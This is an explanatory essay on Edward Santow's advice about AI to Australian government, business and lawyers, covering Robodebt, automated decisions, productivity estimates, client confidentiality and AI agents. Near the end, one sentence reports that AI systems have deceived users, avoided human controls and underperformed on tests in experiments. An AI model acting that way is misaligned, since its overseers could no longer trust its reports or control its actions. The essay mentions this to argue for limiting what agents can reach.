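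However, the rules cover only frontier developers, so they would not bind the police in the face-matching example, and probably not the software's maker either. In another speech, Charlton separates AI safety into two "horizons", one for everyday matters, such as automated decisions about people's finances, and one for frontier risks. Most of Santow's examples are everyday matters, but the government has proposed its new regulator for frontier risks.

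Even so, the government has moved away from Charlton's original reasoning, since it now wants both a specialist AI regulator and a new statute. Computer Weekly reports that in July 2026 Albanese said the government had until then dealt with AI issue by issue and sector by sector, and promised a "single, national framework". The contents of this framework differ from HTI's proposal, although the two sound similar. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page describes standards on energy, water and copyright, and the November announcement added duties for frontier developers. Neither includes a general duty on organisations that use high-risk AI, or a presumption that they are liable for the decisions they make with it.

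## What does he advise government, business and lawyers to do with AI?

Santow wants government, companies and lawyers to use AI, and most of his advice is about what they should do beforehand. He begins his advice to government with Robodebt, which didn't use AI.

### Robodebt and automated decisions

According to InnovationAus' *Robodebt was technology 'beta testing' on most vulnerable citizens*, the scheme averaged a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax data and compared the result with what the person had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency. For example, someone might earn $26,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, and truthfully report no income while on benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, so this person appears to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

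The government raised debts against 443,000 people this way. Its letters didn't explain the basis of the debts (Human Technology Institute, *HTI welcomes the Albanese Government’s commitment to address significant policy failures*, 2023), so recipients could hardly tell whether the debts were wrong.

Santow and his co-author Daniel Nellor told LexisNexis that Robodebt used "a very simple algorithm". Davis and colleagues also call the algorithm crude and say Robodebt was not an AI system. The government expected the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years, but it led to $2.4 billion in payouts. Some of the payouts returned people's own money, so they weren't all a new cost, but the savings had disappeared too.

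The AI scientist Anton van den Hengel draws a different lesson in LSJ's *AI doesn't make decisions*. He says computers merely automated "a really bad decision", and that AI wouldn't have made it. The second claim is doubtful, because Davis and colleagues describe a Dutch system that used machine learning and falsely accused people of childcare fraud. It affected 35,000 families, and the Dutch government resigned over it in 2021.

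Santow's remedy is strong rules for automation, with no return to paper files. Sacher and Santow (2025), in *Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government*, told the Attorney-General's Department that automation could transform much of what government does. Their conditions include these:

- the agency has a legal basis for the system and can explain its decisions in plain English;
- computers don't exercise discretion, except in exceptional circumstances;
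- someone independent reviews and approves the system before the agency adopts it;
- the agency tells people when automation was material to a decision, and how to challenge it;
- people don't have to answer for the system's errors, and the agency tells them when an error has affected them;
- a public register lists the systems in use.

A proper check of the legal basis would probably have stopped Robodebt at the start. Sacher and Santow add that an agency using AI must show that the system's answers to the same inputs don't get worse over time. This is hard for an agency that rents a language model, because the supplier may replace the model every few months.

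They model their plan for independent review on the New South Wales government's AI Review Committee. Santow has been a member of that committee, according to his biography at the Australian Institute of Company Directors, so he knows it well but isn't a neutral judge of it.

Federal practice still falls short of these conditions. In The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt* (2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney describes a program that now calculates aged care packages. A human assesses the older person and enters the data, but can't change the program's result. The disability insurance agency was planning a similar system. Chaney says that even a successful request for review leads only to another assessment and another decision by the program.

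Sacher and Santow would let a human substitute a different decision, provided it was no less accurate and didn't breach human rights. A fixed formula prevents two officials from giving the same person different packages, but nobody has the power to correct it in a case its designers didn't foresee. Chaney, like Santow, supports automation and wants a legal framework for it.

Davis and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit of the Australian Taxation Office, which found 43 AI models in production. About 32 of them (74%) had no completed data ethics assessment. The Tax Office also lacked clearly defined arrangements for approving tests. These findings don't prove that any of the models harmed a taxpayer, but the Tax Office couldn't show that it had checked properly for harm.

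### The $116 billion argument

The advice to business grew partly out of a dispute about AI's economic benefits and costs. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* estimated that AI would probably add more than $116 billion to the Australian economy over a decade. Davis and colleagues complained that the Commission gave no comparable estimate of the costs. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* made much the same objection.

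Davis and colleagues suggest estimating the harm by multiplying the rate at which organisations adopt AI for critical decisions by the rate of failure or misuse and the damage each failure does. They don't supply the numbers, and the failure rate would be very hard to find. They asked the government to commission independent modelling.

In its final report, the Productivity Commission (2025) kept the estimate but acknowledged how rough it was. Studies had put the gain in multifactor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) anywhere from 0.5% to 13% over ten years. The Commission thought a gain above 2.3% was likely, and converted the 2.3% to $116 billion with a "back of the envelope" calculation. The lowest estimate would still give about $26 billion.

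An estimate of harm that counted only direct payouts would probably have left the total positive. It would take about 11 Robodebts to cancel even the $26 billion, and 48 to cancel the $116 billion. But payouts are a poor measure of Robodebt, after which, as Chaney writes, some people lost their lives. Davis and colleagues themselves say that productivity gains can't simply "offset" certain harms and violations of human rights. This is a better argument than pointing out that the estimate is missing, because it would hold however large the gains were.

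Their other complaint is that the interim report expressed the benefit as $4,300 a head, though nothing guarantees that each person receives it. In UTS's *Australia needs regulatory certainty for artificial intelligence* (2025), Santow said in his own name that Australians should share productivity dividends fairly, and that the benefits shouldn't "just flow to big tech companies based overseas".

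The submission also cites evidence that the gains might not arrive. One study reported that 95% of organisations adopting generative AI had seen no return. Another followed 25,000 Danish workers for two years and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Both studies covered early tools, so they are weak evidence about today's far more capable systems. The Danish study also didn't measure output, which can rise without any change in a worker's hours or pay.

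The Commission still held that AI-specific law should be a last resort, and it named the abandoned mandatory guardrails as an example. But it told the government to finish its reviews of gaps in existing law, publish them and act on them. On privacy, it moved closer to HTI's position, replacing its earlier proposal with a recommendation for a general duty to handle personal information fairly and reasonably.

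### Trust, certainty and workers

HTI argues that companies won't get the productivity gains without public trust, legal certainty and the involvement of their workers. In a video published by UTS (2024), Santow advised companies to earn trust by building systems that are safe, transparent, accountable and fair. He said a company could try to market its way out of public distrust, but people would see through it.

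Davis and colleagues cite research by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which only 36% of Australians were willing to trust AI and 78% worried about bad outcomes. But Minderoo's *AI attitudes report* (2025) describes people who use AI for emails, budgets and even health advice despite doubting its accuracy.

Business adoption is harder to measure. The Productivity Commission cites an estimate that 68% of Australian businesses had adopted AI by March 2023. ChatGPT was then four months old, so the estimate must use a very broad definition of AI. *AI Adoption in Australia*, an ANU study done with Google, found that many organisations were still experimenting.

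People don't seem to need to trust AI before they use it. Trust may matter more for how much they let it do. The ANU researchers found that support fell as AI produced a larger share of the content.

The argument about certainty comes from the paper by Brennan, Gibbons and colleagues, which HTI wrote with the e61 Institute. As Davis and colleagues summarise it, AI needs large investments that a firm can't easily reverse and that take years to pay off. A small change in the rules can make such an investment no longer worthwhile, so firms wait. An adviser at the Governance Institute of Australia said in AAP's *No rules, no use* that organisations were delaying AI investments for this reason.

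A firm promise never to regulate would provide certainty only if people believed it, and HTI argues that they shouldn't, because states will regulate AI themselves and a scandal will force the government to reverse course. Charlton accepted this reasoning in his speech to HTI and warned against lurching "from light touch to over-correction", but he presented the National AI Plan as the source of certainty. HTI was right that a light-touch policy might not last. Within a year of the Plan, the government had announced a new national framework and then a regulator.

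Santow dislikes what he calls the "AI guru model", in which one specialist is responsible for everything. On the podcast that Mukherjee wrote up, he said he prefers a chief AI officer who works as an ambassador across departments, so that the board and frontline staff both understand the technology. He also helped to develop the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, after hearing that industry wanted "no more fluffy principles". HTI gives boards fuller guidance in *A Director's Guide to AI Governance*, published with the Australian Institute of Company Directors in 2024. The guide is the two institutes' joint advice, not necessarily Santow's personal view.

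On workers, Santow gives the example of nurses who have to cope with false alarms from hospital systems. The nurses know which alarms are useless, but a manager who never asks them won't find out. HTI's research on this, *Invisible Bystanders* and *From Invisible to Involved*, is the institute's work. Santow's co-director Nicholas Davis and their colleague Llewellyn Spink wrote the article that presented it to general readers. Santow's contribution is a submission he co-wrote that relies on the research.

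The submission overstates the benefits of engaging workers on AI. It says that organisations which do so get 5.9 times more financial benefit and 2.1 times the return on investment. According to the submission's footnote, the first figure compares organisations by whether employees personally get value from AI, and it measures the likelihood of a significant benefit, not its size. The second is a return that companies expected from concentrating on a few uses of AI. A third figure comes from a 2019 survey about whether employees feel heard, conducted years before ChatGPT. Companies such as the Commonwealth Bank and Klarna, which cut jobs in favour of AI and then backtracked, provide better evidence, though these are only a few cases.

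Workers may also need protection from the software. Davis and colleagues describe Amazon warehouse staff in Australia whose employer monitors them constantly and may penalise them for missing targets. An article from the Human Technology Institute (HTI), listed on the page for *HTI submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025), calls for laws against such harmful surveillance, but it is an institute piece. New South Wales and Victoria were already reforming their own laws in 2025, which HTI took as a sign of the patchwork that federal inaction would produce.

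### Confidential facts in a prompt

Santow's most practical advice to lawyers is about what they type into a chatbot. He told QLS Proctor that they can safely ask for the elements of negligence. The answer will be generic, much like a textbook's.

The facts that most improve a chatbot's answer are often the ones a lawyer most needs to protect. Suppose a customer slipped on a loose tile in a client's café, and the client has told her solicitor that she had known about the tile for two weeks. If the solicitor adds this to the prompt, he can get a much better answer, covering why her knowledge makes it harder to argue that she took reasonable care and what else to ask her. But he has also given a technology company a damaging admission made in confidence. Legal privilege normally keeps such conversations from the other side, and disclosing them can put that protection at risk.

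In the UTS video Santow said flatly that people at work can't enter sensitive client information into generative AI. That rule was sensible for a free public chatbot in 2024, but it is too broad for a system that a firm runs under strict confidentiality terms. The Supreme Court of New South Wales drew this distinction in a practice note that took effect in February 2025. The note barred lawyers from entering certain protected material, such as documents produced on subpoena, unless the material would stay in a controlled environment and wouldn't train the model. Lawyers also had to verify every citation in written submissions, and couldn't rely on AI alone to do it.

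### Junior lawyers and leads

Santow worries that junior lawyers may miss errors in research done with AI, because "sometimes you don't know what you don't know". Experienced lawyers catch errors more easily but need the help less. Santow admits that he has no easy solution to this problem.

In *Murray v Victoria*, a 2025 native title case in the Federal Court, a junior solicitor used an online research tool to prepare citations, some of which were false. The judge ordered the firm to pay the resulting costs. Making the firm pay gives senior lawyers a reason to check citations, although checking takes up some of the time AI was meant to save.

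Santow said he wished he had been more willing early in his career to tell a boss when he was doing a task for the first time. Similar openness may help juniors who use AI. If they say when a task is new to them and which parts came from AI, their supervisor at least knows what to check.

He prefers to use AI to suggest arguments or lines of research that the lawyer hasn't considered. If a suggestion is wrong, the lawyer loses perhaps half an hour, whereas a false citation in a filed document can mislead a court. He thinks this use augments a lawyer's abilities, but has said that the technology "ain't ready for prime time" as a replacement for lawyers.

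### Advice for the age of agents

That judgement is now out of date, because AI agents carry out long tasks and a firm can ask for a finished memorandum as easily as for a list of ideas. Santow did expect progress. In 2024 he said that AI was at its "Wright Brothers stage" and was going to get much better. Asking AI only for leads is still cautious, but as a general limit it would now leave much of AI's ability unused.

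His advice on confidentiality matters more with agents, but it needs to change. A chatbot receives only what the lawyer gives it, while an agent with access to a firm's files may open a privileged document that nobody mentioned. The firm therefore has to control what the agent can reach and where it can send information. It also can't assume that an agent will stay within the limits it is told to follow. ADM+S notes that AI systems have deceived users and avoided human controls in experiments, and have underperformed when they detected a test. In the University of Sydney's *Australia's National AI Plan released* (2025), the AI ethicist Rebecca Johnson compares governing agents with existing law to regulating drones with road rules.

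Santow told QLS Proctor that he was most excited about socio-technical systems, which give people and machines the work each does best. He thought people were still bad at designing these systems and often gave the machine too much power, or too little to do something basic. The idea fits agents best. In a law firm, an agent might search thousands of documents and draft a chronology, while a solicitor interviews the client and decides what to concede.

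AI keeps improving, so a division of labour between people and machines that made sense in 2025 may already be out of date. If ability were the only test, people would have less and less to do. Under Santow's rules for government, it also matters who has to answer for the decision. An AI agent may well calculate an aged care package more accurately than an official, but a person who receives too little still needs someone with the power to correct it.
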